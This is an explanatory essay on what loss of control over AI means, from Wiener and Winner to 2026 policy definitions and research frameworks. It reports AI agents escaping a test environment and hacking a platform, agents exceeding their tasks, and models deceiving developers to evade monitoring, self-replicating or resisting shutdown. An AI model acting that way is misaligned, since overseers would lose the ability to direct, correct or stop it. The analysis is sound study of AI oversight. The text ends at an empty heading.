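# Is AI out of control? What loss of control over AI systems means, and who can steer the companies that build them

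## Three claims behind the phrase "AI is out of control"

The common complaint that "AI is out of control" can mean at least three things. Some people mean that AI systems do things their operators did not direct and cannot stop (the escape claim). Others mean that nobody understands the systems, or nobody outside the companies that build them (the opacity claim). Still others mean that nobody can steer those companies or the pace at which they work (the steering claim). People easily confuse the three because "AI" can refer to a piece of software, a product or a whole industry, and "control" can mean stopping a thing, predicting it or setting its course.

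### Models, agents and the people around them

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A computer adjusts the weights during training; engineers do not choose them by hand. The first stage of training uses billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a further stage, the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises unwanted ones.

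People seldom use a model on its own. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software. An AI agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. A chatbot can suggest a recipe, while an agent that uses the same model and has a shopping account can order the ingredients, and may send the shop a wrong order before anyone has checked it.

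The developer of a model is the company that trains it, and frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses a model in a product or process. The user gives the model a task. If a phone company runs its customer-service chatbot on a model it rents from OpenAI, OpenAI is the developer, the phone company is the deployer and the customer with a billing problem is the user. One firm can fill all three roles, since developers also use their models internally, where outsiders see the least of them.

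Many developers keep their models' weights on machines they control and sell access to the models. Others publish the weights, so anyone can run a copy of these open-weight models, and nobody can recall the copies.

### The ordinary means of control

People direct and restrain these systems by half a dozen ordinary means.

| Means | What it does | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Shapes what the model tends to do and to refuse | The developer; a deployer can train a model further for its own purposes |
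| Instructions | Tell the model in ordinary language what to do in a given setting | Developer, deployer and user, each adding their own |
| Permissions | Fix which files, accounts, tools and networks an agent can reach | Mostly the deployer; the user, for personal accounts |
| Monitoring | Shows what the system is doing; a filter can also block harmful inputs and outputs | Developer and deployer |
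| Withdrawing access | Closes an account or takes a model off the market | The developer, against deployers and users; the deployer, against users |
| Shutdown | Stops the program or the machine it runs on | Whoever runs the computers |

Training and instructions act through the model, so they work only as far as its behaviour follows them, and no developer can check every case beforehand. Permissions and shutdown act from outside the model. They work whatever the model outputs, provided that the restrictions have no gaps and somebody acts in time, which depends on monitoring. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor, withdraw or shut down the copies other people run, and that control passes to whoever downloaded them.

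All of this concerns AI systems and gives a citizen, a regulator or a worried employee no influence over the company that trains the model. For that they need a lever, meaning a way to change what a developer builds, releases or withdraws. Examples include a vote on the board, a law or a supplier's refusal to deliver chips.

### How the claims come apart

A small, invented case illustrates the escape claim. A shop owner has an AI agent answer her suppliers' emails overnight. In the morning she finds that it has also cancelled two orders, and when she tries to halt it, messages keep going out from a queue she cannot reach. Her complaint is that the agent did something she had not directed and that she could not stop it. Either problem can occur alone. If one click had halted the agent, the cancellations would have been a fault but hardly an escape.

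The claim that AI is opaque can mean that developers withhold what they know about their systems, or that they don't fully understand them either. A teacher might paste the same essay into a marking tool twice and get a B and then a D. Bengio and colleagues confirm that current systems can give inconsistent outputs for identical inputs. The tool's developer may be able to explain the two marks but choose not to, in which case disclosure would provide the explanation. But if the developer's own engineers are as puzzled as the teacher, there is no explanation to disclose. The evidence of secrecy is fairly clear. Bengio and colleagues find that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and test most of the advanced models, and they add that some of the withholding protects legitimate trade secrets.

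The steering claim also has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, a company's executives can change its course, but nobody outside the company can. In the stronger version, even the executives cannot, because the company would lose out to competitors if they tried. Suppose an accountancy firm's software gains an AI assistant in a routine update. The staff dislike it, clients object, and a member of parliament writes a letter, but the software's maker keeps the assistant because it thinks it would otherwise lose business to rivals.

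Each of these claims can be true when the other two are false. For example, a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can escape even when it isn't opaque and the person responsible isn't hard to steer. Its author may understand every line of the code and be ready to obey any court, but neither would bring the copies back.

A hospital might use a model to score chest scans even though nobody can explain how it arrives at the scores. The model has no tools or network access. Doctors can overrule it, the hospital can switch it off, and the manufacturer would withdraw it if a regulator told it to. The model is opaque, but people still control it, and its maker answers to the authorities. By contrast, a workplace surveillance program could be fully documented and do exactly what the company that sells it wants, while the employees it monitors and everyone else outside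 the boardroom have no influence over it.

So evidence for one claim often has little bearing on another. An agent that breaks out of a test environment is evidence about permissions and monitoring, but it doesn't show whether a legislature could halt the company that ran the test. The problems these claims describe do affect each other in practice (it is harder to stop something one doesn't understand), but those causal links have to be shown case by case.

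### From Wiener to the 2023 open letter

The worry about losing control of machines is older than the AI industry. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had named cybernetics, raised it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science* that May. He disputed the argument that a machine must always stay open to human interference because nothing can come out of it that nobody put in. He pointed to programs that learned to play checkers. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them, and to that extent, he thought, they had escaped their makers' completely effective control.

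Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand any machine. His main argument was that a machine works faster than its operators think, so they may understand it only after it has done damage. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he gets no signal of where his limbs are. An operator may likewise have a working off switch but learn too late that he should have used it. Wiener therefore warned that people who use a "mechanical agency with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere" had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

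News reports sometimes turn this into a different prediction. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), an Associated Press report, traces the fear to Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would eventually take control, and credits Wiener with warning that machines would seek objectives of their own. Wiener did take seriously the idea that machines might come to dominate people, but the danger he worked out in detail was that machines would pursue the purposes people gave them too literally, and too fast for people to correct them.

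By the 1970s the complaint had spread to technology in general. The political theorist Langdon Winner collected versions of it from physicists, economists and novelists. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) defined their common belief as the idea that technology "follows its own course, independent of human direction". He found the idea bizarre if taken at face value, and asked why so many sensible people held it. He concluded that three old assumptions had stopped matching experience: that people know best what they have made, that they firmly control it, and that tools are neutral.

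The complaints Winner sorted under these headings are fairly similar to today's. People said that they did not understand what was happening around them, and that technology, the supposed slave, would not obey. His third group fits less neatly. It covers tools that reshape the purposes they serve, and large systems whose supposed managers end up following the system's requirements. The latter comes close to the strong version of the steering claim. Winner remarked that every bureaucrat or expert he had met complained of having no real power.

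Two of Winner's cautions about the phrase still apply. First, calling something out of control assumes that it ought to be under control, so somebody has to say whose. Second, the phrase can be used to excuse people from blame. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, blamed runaway technology for part of the Nazi regime's crimes, a defence that Winner rejected. Winner also quoted a critic of the whole idea, Seymour Melman, who wrote of military technology that "Men may be captives, but only of other men." He granted that such objections made a great deal of sense, but continued his inquiry because he thought the usual ways of talking about politics left something out.

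The best-known use of the phrase about AI is in an open letter from March 2023 that gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. One sentence in the letter makes all three claims. The phrase itself describes the competition among laboratories, "an out-of-control race", which is the steering claim. The sentence also says the laboratories are building minds that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control", which makes the opacity and escape claims.

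### The phrase in 2026

The phrase came back in force in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a locked test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). People used the hack to support the escape claim and the employees' request to support the steering claim, and then moved between the two quite freely.

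On 10 August, the US senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that stories of their companies "losing control of the AI technology" appeared almost every day (Sanders 2026). This is the escape claim. He also called AI a technology that "nobody can fully understand, predict or control", which combines the opacity and escape claims in nearly the same verbs as the 2023 letter. His complaint that the companies were "still racing ahead" is the steering claim. But he then asked the three men to pause, and promised that he and his Senate colleagues would act if they did not. That request makes sense only if executives can stop, or lawmakers can make them. Sanders is therefore saying that nobody is steering towards safety, even though somebody could.

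The technology writer John Battelle spent the same month among financiers, artists and politicians. In *The Essential Question* (2026), he reports that they kept asking whether the technology "and the leadership behind it" had passed out of "our control". Their question combines escape with the weaker form of the steering claim, with "our" meaning the public's. Battelle also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who separated the two when he named the biggest risks as AI too powerful to control and power too centralised. Elon Musk reportedly told his staff that models will inevitably pass beyond human control, and that SpaceX's AI division must therefore build the technology before others do. Battelle calls this a contradiction. The argument at least has a gap, since building the technology first helps only if the builder keeps some of the control that Musk expects everybody to lose.

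Much of the news coverage uses a looser definition. Veiga explains that an agent "goes rogue" when it acts beyond the task it was given. An agent that books a more expensive hotel than its user asked for would qualify, even if the user can cancel within a minute. This definition keeps the part of the escape claim about acting without direction but drops the part about whether people can stop the system.

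Alberto Garzón, an economist and former Spanish government minister, rejects the escape claim but accepts a form of the steering claim. In *Have we lost control over AI?*, Garzón (2026) argues that a system can act only through infrastructure, permissions and objectives that people designed and deployed. In his view, "a minority has always held that control", and the majority never had any. His argument updates Melman's reply, and its point about power deserves consideration whatever happens in the laboratories.

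It is weaker as a denial of escape. Garzón writes that people program all of an AI's internal objectives in advance, which fits poorly with a training process that rewards outputs and produces weights that nobody wrote. He adds that whoever deployed the system without controls is responsible even for behaviour nobody foresaw. That may well be right, but people can be responsible for a system they cannot control.

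## What it is to be in control of something

People who argue about whether AI is under control seldom explain what control is. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in the research literature, where even long discussions of loss of control do not first establish what people stand to lose. They start from what people want rather than from the machine, and define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Their example is a farmer who cannot cook and so stays hungry however good his harvest.

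Each part of the definition excludes something. Nobody can attain a goal that breaks the laws of physics, such as travelling faster than light. A lottery player may win, but cannot do so reliably without cheating. The definition also excludes goals that come about by themselves. Most people want the sun to rise every morning, and it does, but nobody controls it. Chin and colleagues set no general threshold for "plausibly" or "reliably". An engineer may want a machine to run 95% of the time, while the owner of a small business may just want to stay solvent.

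*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) uses a more conventional definition, in which A controls B if A can influence B to bring about the states that A desires. This definition always specifies a thing being controlled. Chin and colleagues deliberately leave that out of theirs to separate control over AI systems from control over the things people care about, such as the food supply. A baker with no influence over the AI in her supplier's warehouse may still get her flour on time, or she may go without because the AI did exactly what the supplier wanted. The escape claim concerns the AI system itself, but the goal-based definition can cover it too. People control an AI agent if they can decide what it should do, including that it should stop, and can reliably get that result.

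### Four requirements

Anyone in control has to be able to set goals and change them. A tourist who meets a traffic jam on the way to the airport can take another road, book a later flight or call off the trip. If he can't give up his original route, he may lose the whole holiday. Chin and colleagues describe how AI can cause this kind of failure even when it works perfectly. A company buys an expensive system to pursue certain goals, and nobody can easily redirect it. When its needs change, the company keeps the old goals because replacing the system would cost too much.

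Achieving a goal takes a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, in which each round of sensing picks up the effects of the last intervention. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it failed to classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. The loop broke between sensing and deciding, rather than at sensing, as it does in Wiener's patient with ataxia.

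A loop can run as designed and still have too few responses for the situations that arise. Chin and colleagues use the term "requisite variety" for having enough responses. A heating system lacks it if it is too weak for a blizzard, or if its thermostat takes a reading only once a year. Courts are running into this problem with AI-generated evidence, which takes far less effort to fake than to check. A court that can deal with one forgery may not be able to deal with hundreds. Judges have lost some control over their courts in this case, even though no AI system has taken it.

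Finally, the parts of an organisation must not work against its larger goals, though they can have different goals of their own. A delivery company has no reason to care whether a driver wants to learn the guitar, as long as he practises after work. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline's policy did not allow. Chin and colleagues suppose that the chatbot was optimised for appearing helpful, a sub-goal that usually serves an airline but here worked against it.

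These requirements can conflict. An agent with permission to issue refunds, rewrite orders and contact suppliers can handle more situations than one that only answers questions, but it also has more ways to act against its owner. The four requirements also overlap, so a single failure can fit more than one of them. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal could not cope with the cold, which can be seen as a lack of variety. NASA also launched that morning under pressure to keep a schedule, so the failure can equally be seen as a conflict between the goals of launching quickly and launching safely.

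### How many responses are enough

The idea of requisite variety comes from the psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) treats regulation as a matter of counting the different disturbances, the different responses, and the different outcomes that remain.

Suppose that eight kinds of weather would cool a room by anything from 0 to 7 degrees, and that a heater has four settings, which add 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees. The caretaker wants the room to end up in as few different states as possible. This is the best that he can do:

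| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling by the weather | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Heating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Room, compared with target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

No plan could reduce the two kinds of outcome to one. The same setting gives a different temperature in each kind of weather, so the caretaker would need eight settings to get the same temperature in all eight. With four, he can get the same temperature in at most four kinds of weather, so the eight kinds produce at least two temperatures. Ashby's law is often written in bits, where each bit doubles the number of possibilities. Eight disturbances are 3 bits and four responses are 2 bits, which leaves at least 1 bit, or two kinds of outcome.

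The law is about how many different outcomes there are, not how bad they are. A sensible caretaker would ignore the table on cold days and run the heater at full power. The rooms would then be 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees too cold, so their temperatures would vary more than if he followed the table, but they would be more comfortable.

The proof assumes that if the response stays the same, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. That is true of the heater but not of every means of control. Cutting the power to a computer stops a program whatever it was doing, so a single response deals with any number of disturbances. Ashby's law therefore doesn't show that people cannot stop an AI system that can do more things than they have responses for. The law is more of a problem for people who want to keep the system running and get useful work from it, since they need different corrections for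 different errors.

One can also reduce the disturbances before they arrive. The online entry *The Law of Requisite Variety* includes this in its formula, V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where V is variety in bits, E is the outcomes, D is the disturbances, R is the responses, and K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs. If insulation lets the eight kinds of weather cool the room by only 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees, K is 1 bit. Then 3 − 2 − 1 leaves 0 bits, which means a single outcome, so the old heater is good enough. Similarly, when AI made low-quality papers easy to produce, an open-access archive of research papers stopped considering computer-science surveys and position papers that had not already passed peer review, so fewer of them reached its moderators.

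Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objected that Ashby's principle is a "limited tautology" rather than a general law, and that people who take it for an empirical truth may miss other ways to design a controller. The first objection seems right, because the principle follows by arithmetic once the assumption is granted, and the only empirical question is whether the assumption holds. But the principle can still help someone who has planned for four kinds of trouble and is about to face eight.

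### In control for whom, and at what level

In early 2026 Stella Laurenzo, the AI director of the chip maker AMD, complained publicly that Anthropic's model Claude had got worse after a February update. She wrote that her team put in the same effort, but the model used 80 times as many requests and 64 times as many output tokens (the fragments of text a model produces) and gave worse results. Chin and colleagues mention the episode because it suggests that users can overestimate what their tools will let them achieve.

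It also fits their point that control is relative to a person, because the user lost control of Claude and the developer did not. By Laurenzo's account, her team had been getting what it wanted from Claude and then no longer could, though it had changed nothing itself. Anthropic still decided which version of Claude to offer, and could alter or withdraw it. If the company did not intend the decline, it missed a goal of its own, but it could still correct the error.

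Whether someone has lost control also depends on the level of the goal. If Laurenzo's team had switched to another model and finished its software on time, it would have lost control of a working method but not of the product. But losing control at one level can lead to losing it at a higher one. The Titanic could have stayed afloat with four of its watertight compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened five. The crew lost the ship, and most of the people aboard died. Some of the survivors lost their luggage and missed their planned arrival date but still reached America.

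Chin and colleagues express this with a function f(g, s), which equals yes if g is a plausible goal and s is a system that can reliably achieve it. A system here can be any set of people and tools. Somebody is in control of a goal g if they have some s available for which f(g, s) = yes. The same person can be in control of g but not of another goal h, even if h is part of g. To answer "Is it under control?", we therefore need to know who is supposed to be in control and of which goal.

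### Machines that interpret their orders

Unlike a thermostat, which carries out a setting, an AI system has to interpret a request. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four types of control by how much interpreting the machine does. Its example is a self-driving car whose passenger calls out "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
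- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder.
- Under intention-based control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order. It takes the passenger to the gym because a workout would do him good.

Yampolskiy calls the third type "aligned control". Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) renamed it in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* to avoid confusion with the alignment of AI in general. They also repeat his argument that explicit control can never be complete. Suppose someone orders a machine, "Disobey me". If the machine obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has done what it was told. So no machine can carry out every possible order. Neither can a human clerk, and the paradox gives no reason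 to doubt that a machine can follow ordinary orders such as "Stop the car". Under the goal-based definition, the person who says "Disobey me" has set an unattainable goal.

Yampolskiy's weightier argument is that people give contradictory and sometimes malicious orders, so an AI that people control may do harm. An AI that makes the decisions itself may avoid that harm, but then people are no longer in control. He concludes that neither arrangement provides both control and safety, and that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He is writing about the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and grants that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable. Chin and colleagues agree that nobody ever has absolute control over anything, but they disagree with Yampolskiy about whether less can be enough. He thinks it can't, because he holds that there is no partial safety when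 humanity's survival is at stake.

Between the extremes, Uuk and colleagues see a trade-off: the more freedom a system has to interpret requests, the safer it may be and the less control people have over it. Under the goal-based definition, that freedom can either increase or reduce control. A passenger who wanted a restroom has more control in a car that can work this out, but if he felt sick and needed to get out immediately, he has less. The passenger taken to the gym is clearly not in control, even if he enjoys the workout, because he did not set the goal.

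### Meaningful human control

Many people in the debate over autonomous weapons have asked for "meaningful human control". In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The tracking condition is that a system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition is that the system's behaviour must be traceable to at least one person, among those who designed or use it, who understands its capabilities and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

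A drone that attacks soldiers who are trying to surrender fails the tracking condition, even if an operator is sitting beside an abort button. The tracing condition fails if the drone's designers and operators never learned its limits, even if the strike goes exactly as ordered. Neither condition requires anyone to steer the drone from moment to moment.

This is more demanding than the goal-based definition, which allows any goal, however bad, and so counts a dictator who reliably finds dissidents with facial recognition as in control. The tracing condition also ties control to responsibility. Garzón would hold deployers responsible even for outcomes they did not expect, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see it as a sign that meaningful control is missing when the responsible person does not understand the system.

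### Alignment, oversight and predictability

An AI system is aligned with a person or company if it pursues the objectives they intend. Uuk and colleagues argue that a system perfectly aligned with its developer stays controllable, but that people may still control a misaligned one through other safety measures. For example, an agent with bad aims can do little harm in a sealed environment with a working off switch.

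*Position* (2026), a paper on controllability, gives alignment a smaller role. Alignment shapes what a system does by default, while controllability is about whether the system remains subject to explicit authority when its default behaviour is inadequate, contested or unsafe. A perfectly aligned model would also defer to its overseers, so a failure of control is commonly seen as unfinished alignment. But developers cannot test every case, so they cannot be sure that a model is perfectly aligned. Even a model that serves its developer's intentions perfectly can leave its user without control. The paper acknowledges that separate means of control can lead to too much blocking, too many refusals and unnecessary human interventions. It treats these drawbacks as a reason for better design, and they do seem a poor reason to rely on alignment alone.

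Oversight means that people watch what a system does and have the authority and the means to intervene. It can contribute to control, but an organisation can have an oversight procedure and still lack control. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler that it called a "tank" with the slogan "Thwack it on the table". Many Koreans thought that it mocked the country's pro-democracy movement, and the company's chief executive lost their job. According to Chin and colleagues, the company's investigation found that a generative AI tool had allegedly produced the slogan when asked for a rhyming phrase. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process. Some signed without opening the attachments, nobody raised the historical connection, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval.

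Predictability is harder to separate from control. To control something, people need to predict whether the outcome they care about will occur and what will happen if they intervene. Uuk and colleagues write that people who cannot predict a system's actions cannot reliably control them, which is too strong if it means every action. A shepherd with a good dog can bring a flock home without knowing where each sheep will step. The programmers who lost to their own checkers programs could not foresee the moves, but they could still end the game. People can also predict many things they do not control, such as the sunrise.

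### Two objections to worrying about control

The computer scientist Edward Lee has argued that people never had control of technology, so they cannot lose it. The social theorists Watson and Brezovec similarly regard control of politics and public debate as a fantasy, because outsiders can disturb such systems but cannot command them. They recommend "attunement" instead, which means observing how a system works and intervening in ways that fit its logic.

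Chin and colleagues reply to Watson and Brezovec that this is very close to their own idea of control. They keep the word because they need a way to distinguish a government that can steer events towards its goals from one that cannot. Their account also contains an answer to Lee, whose objection works only if control is all or nothing. A truck driver never has perfect control of the truck, but he has much less when he skids on a wet road. Lee's point still means that anyone who says "we" are losing control of technology has to show that some identifiable group once had it, which is harder to show for humanity than for a truck driver.

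The philosopher Sven Nyholm questions whether control is always worth having. Control can be direct or indirect, robust or fragile, and its value depends on what one controls. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people, as in slavery, is not. So some kinds of control over AI systems might also be bad. Vacek answered in 2023 that limited but considerable control over AI is desirable. That sounds reasonable, but it doesn't specify how much control counts as considerable.

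Nyholm's objection is about whether people should have control, so it does not affect whether they do. Its strength depends largely on whether AI systems can be wronged. If they cannot, controlling one is more like controlling a car than owning a slave. But a version of the objection holds either way. A government that uses AI to restrict its citizens gains control that they have good reason not to welcome.

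### Whether the definition is too broad

By the standard of Chin and colleagues, loss of control is common and includes missed trains, damaged goods, lost elections and epidemics. They accept that this means humanity has been losing control at some level for centuries, and that AI far below superintelligence can add to the losses. In their view, failures will always happen, and what matters is whether people can recover from them or whether one failure sets off larger ones. This approach has the advantage of applying to AI products people use today as well as to machines that nobody has built.

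The disadvantage is that calling something a loss of control is no longer much of a warning. Air Canada's unwanted discount, an AI system that nobody can shut down, and nearly every product fault would all count, so a regulator would need another test to decide which deserve attention.

The definition is also hard to apply to humanity as a whole. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that humanity has no central authority or explicit objectives, and that attributing goals to it can be rather subjective. They cite the ozone layer as a success, because people noticed that it was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and saw it begin to recover. But someone who chose lasting peace as humanity's goal would conclude that humanity has never been in control. For a person or a company, we can usually find out what the goal was and check whether they could reach it.

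These problems come more from calling every shortfall a loss of control than from the definition of control. We can keep the definition and reserve "loss of control" for situations in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, though definitions in policy and law differ on how severe and lasting the situation must be. On that narrower usage, Air Canada lost control of what it charged one passenger, but it kept control of its chatbot as long as it could still correct the chatbot or switch it off.

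## How definitions of loss of control differ

Most people who write about loss of control over AI mean that people can no longer manage a system, but they disagree about how bad the situation has to be. Some definitions include an agent that exceeds its instructions for a minute, while others include only systems that people may never bring back under control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared many of these definitions in their *Loss of Control Playbook* and found no consensus. They worry that vague wording will lead people to raise false alarms over minor faults and miss the early signs of serious ones.

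### The main definitions

The European Union has one of the broadest definitions of loss of control. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the risks that arise when people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It also lists possible sources of these risks, including deception, self-replication and resistance to changes of goal. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

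The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defined loss of control as scenarios in which nobody controls one or more AI systems any longer and there is "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues noted that this left open whether a scenario would still count if recovery were possible but very difficult. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues resolved this by defining loss of control as scenarios in which systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible".

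*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, keeps the older definition, in which advanced AI systems come to operate "outside of human control", again with "no clear path to regaining control". The 2025 edition specified systems "such as AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people), but the July 2026 edition drops those words. It also includes two routes to loss of control. In active loss of control, the AI system itself acts to evade or resist human direction. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions until they can no longer effectively review or reverse them.

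In a 2025 report on emergency preparedness, Somani and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, defined loss of control as situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences".

In September 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios. The bill defines these as scenarios in which an AI system does any one of seven things. The first six are acting against its instructions, breaking its operators' rules, changing "safety constraints without authorization", operating "beyond the scope intended", pursuing goals its designers did not intend, and subverting "oversight or shutdown mechanisms". The seventh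 is a catch-all for a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers must report. The law does not define the phrase, but it counts loss of control of a frontier model only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category of incident covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

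| Definition | Must control be unrecoverable? | Must harm follow? | Must the system be highly capable? | What do people lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: Samwald and colleagues | No | No, though the Code concerns only systemic risks | Not by the wording, but it must be a general-purpose model | Control |
| Safety Report 2026: Bengio and colleagues | Yes, or recoverable only at extreme cost | No | No, but it must be general-purpose | Control |
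| Singapore Consensus 2026: Casper and Mindermann | There must be no clear way back | No | Yes, "advanced" | Control |
| RAND: Somani and colleagues | No | Yes, at least potentially catastrophic consequences | It must be autonomous and general-purpose | Oversight |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No | Only under the catch-all | No | Either; disobedience is enough |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, death or injury | Yes, a frontier model | Control, undefined |

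### Whether people can regain control

In other industries, loss of control is often temporary. Stix and colleagues found that in aviation it can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path, and in the car industry it can mean a skid. The EU wording fits this usage. It also suits a code under which developers should look for trouble early, because they don't have to wait until a system is beyond recovery.

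Read literally, though, this definition is very broad. An agent that cheats on a test, or buys something its user only asked it to look up, has briefly escaped reliable direction. Stix and colleagues argue that the drafters probably did not mean to include such cases. The Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a "significant impact on the Union market" and be able to spread at scale. That is a good reason not to count a single unwanted purchase. But a small failure can reveal a large risk, so a developer could not dismiss one just because it did little harm.

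The definitions that require recovery to be difficult exclude trivial cases but are harder to apply. Whether there is a "clear path" back depends on what people know at the time, and "extremely costly" has no stated threshold. The difficulty of recovery also depends on preparation. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that security engineering, such as a physical way to shut down power plants quickly, can make an otherwise impossible recovery possible, though still difficult. Control of the same AI system could therefore be recoverable in one country but not in a neighbouring one.

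Emergency planners need this distinction because a response plan only helps where recovery is possible. Gruetzemacher divides the recoverable cases into accidental and adversarial loss of control. If automated systems accidentally drive each other into a spiral, a circuit breaker like a stock exchange's trading halt may be enough, because the trouble stops once the systems are disconnected. An adversarial system adapts to whatever people try, so officials need a series of stronger measures, from closer monitoring to cutting off networks and power.

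The 2026 Safety Report's definition applies only once control is extremely hard to regain, which is a drawback because intervention is easiest before then. If a company could no longer correct an agent but could still easily unplug the server, it would have lost control under the EU definition but not under the report's.

### Whether harm must follow

Writers also differ on whether losing control is itself a harm or only a danger. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) cite Gomez, who counts it as a psychological harm whatever happens next. They contrast this with the more common view that it is a hazardous state that may or may not lead to harm. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes even an irreversible loss of control as "not necessarily catastrophic".

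Gruetzemacher nevertheless reads the 2026 Safety Report's definition as covering only catastrophic and existential risks, though its wording is broader. For example, a program that copies itself from machine to machine might do so little damage that nobody bothers to remove it, even though removing every copy might be extremely costly. It would meet the definition without causing a catastrophe.

A harm requirement can make a law easier to enforce. Investigators can usually establish whether somebody was injured, but they might argue for months about whether anyone still controlled a model. California's test is therefore practical for incident reports, but it would not cover a model that copied itself to an outside server and then did nothing for a year, unless the entry on deception applied. The RAND wording would be more likely to cover that case, because the consequences need only be potentially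 catastrophic.

Hawley and Blumenthal mention harm only in their catch-all. The natural reading is that the other six behaviours count whether or not they cause harm, so an agent that books a more expensive hotel than its user wanted creates a loss-of-control scenario. A court might instead infer from the word "otherwise" that those six must be harmful too. The breadth of the natural reading is tolerable in a list of behaviours for a government department to test for, but it would make the definition nearly useless for counting emergencies.

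### How capable the system must be

Some definitions of loss of control include how capable the AI system is. The 2024 Gladstone Action Plan, which Stix and colleagues quote, describes a future AI system that becomes "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". Other writers they cite have superintelligence in mind, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell's definition requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

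A definition with a high bar keeps attention on the most dangerous future systems, but it would miss failures that come from how people use weaker ones. In one scenario that Barrett and colleagues describe, control arrangements fail because operators overestimate an AI system and rely on it for a job it cannot do. Bengio and colleagues also point out that the danger depends on how critical the setting is, what the system can reach and what it has permission to do. For example, a model with access to cloud computing could create new computing resources for itself, which a customer-service chatbot would have no opportunity to do.

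Stix and colleagues recommend restricting much the same things, partly because researchers have not agreed which capabilities, at what level, would allow an AI system to cause a loss of control. If that is right, a definition with a capability threshold depends on a value that no one has established.

A definition can also exclude cases by covering only general-purpose AI. Casper and Mindermann explicitly leave out self-driving cars, so their definition doesn't cover the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, however badly the car's control loop failed.

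### Control or oversight

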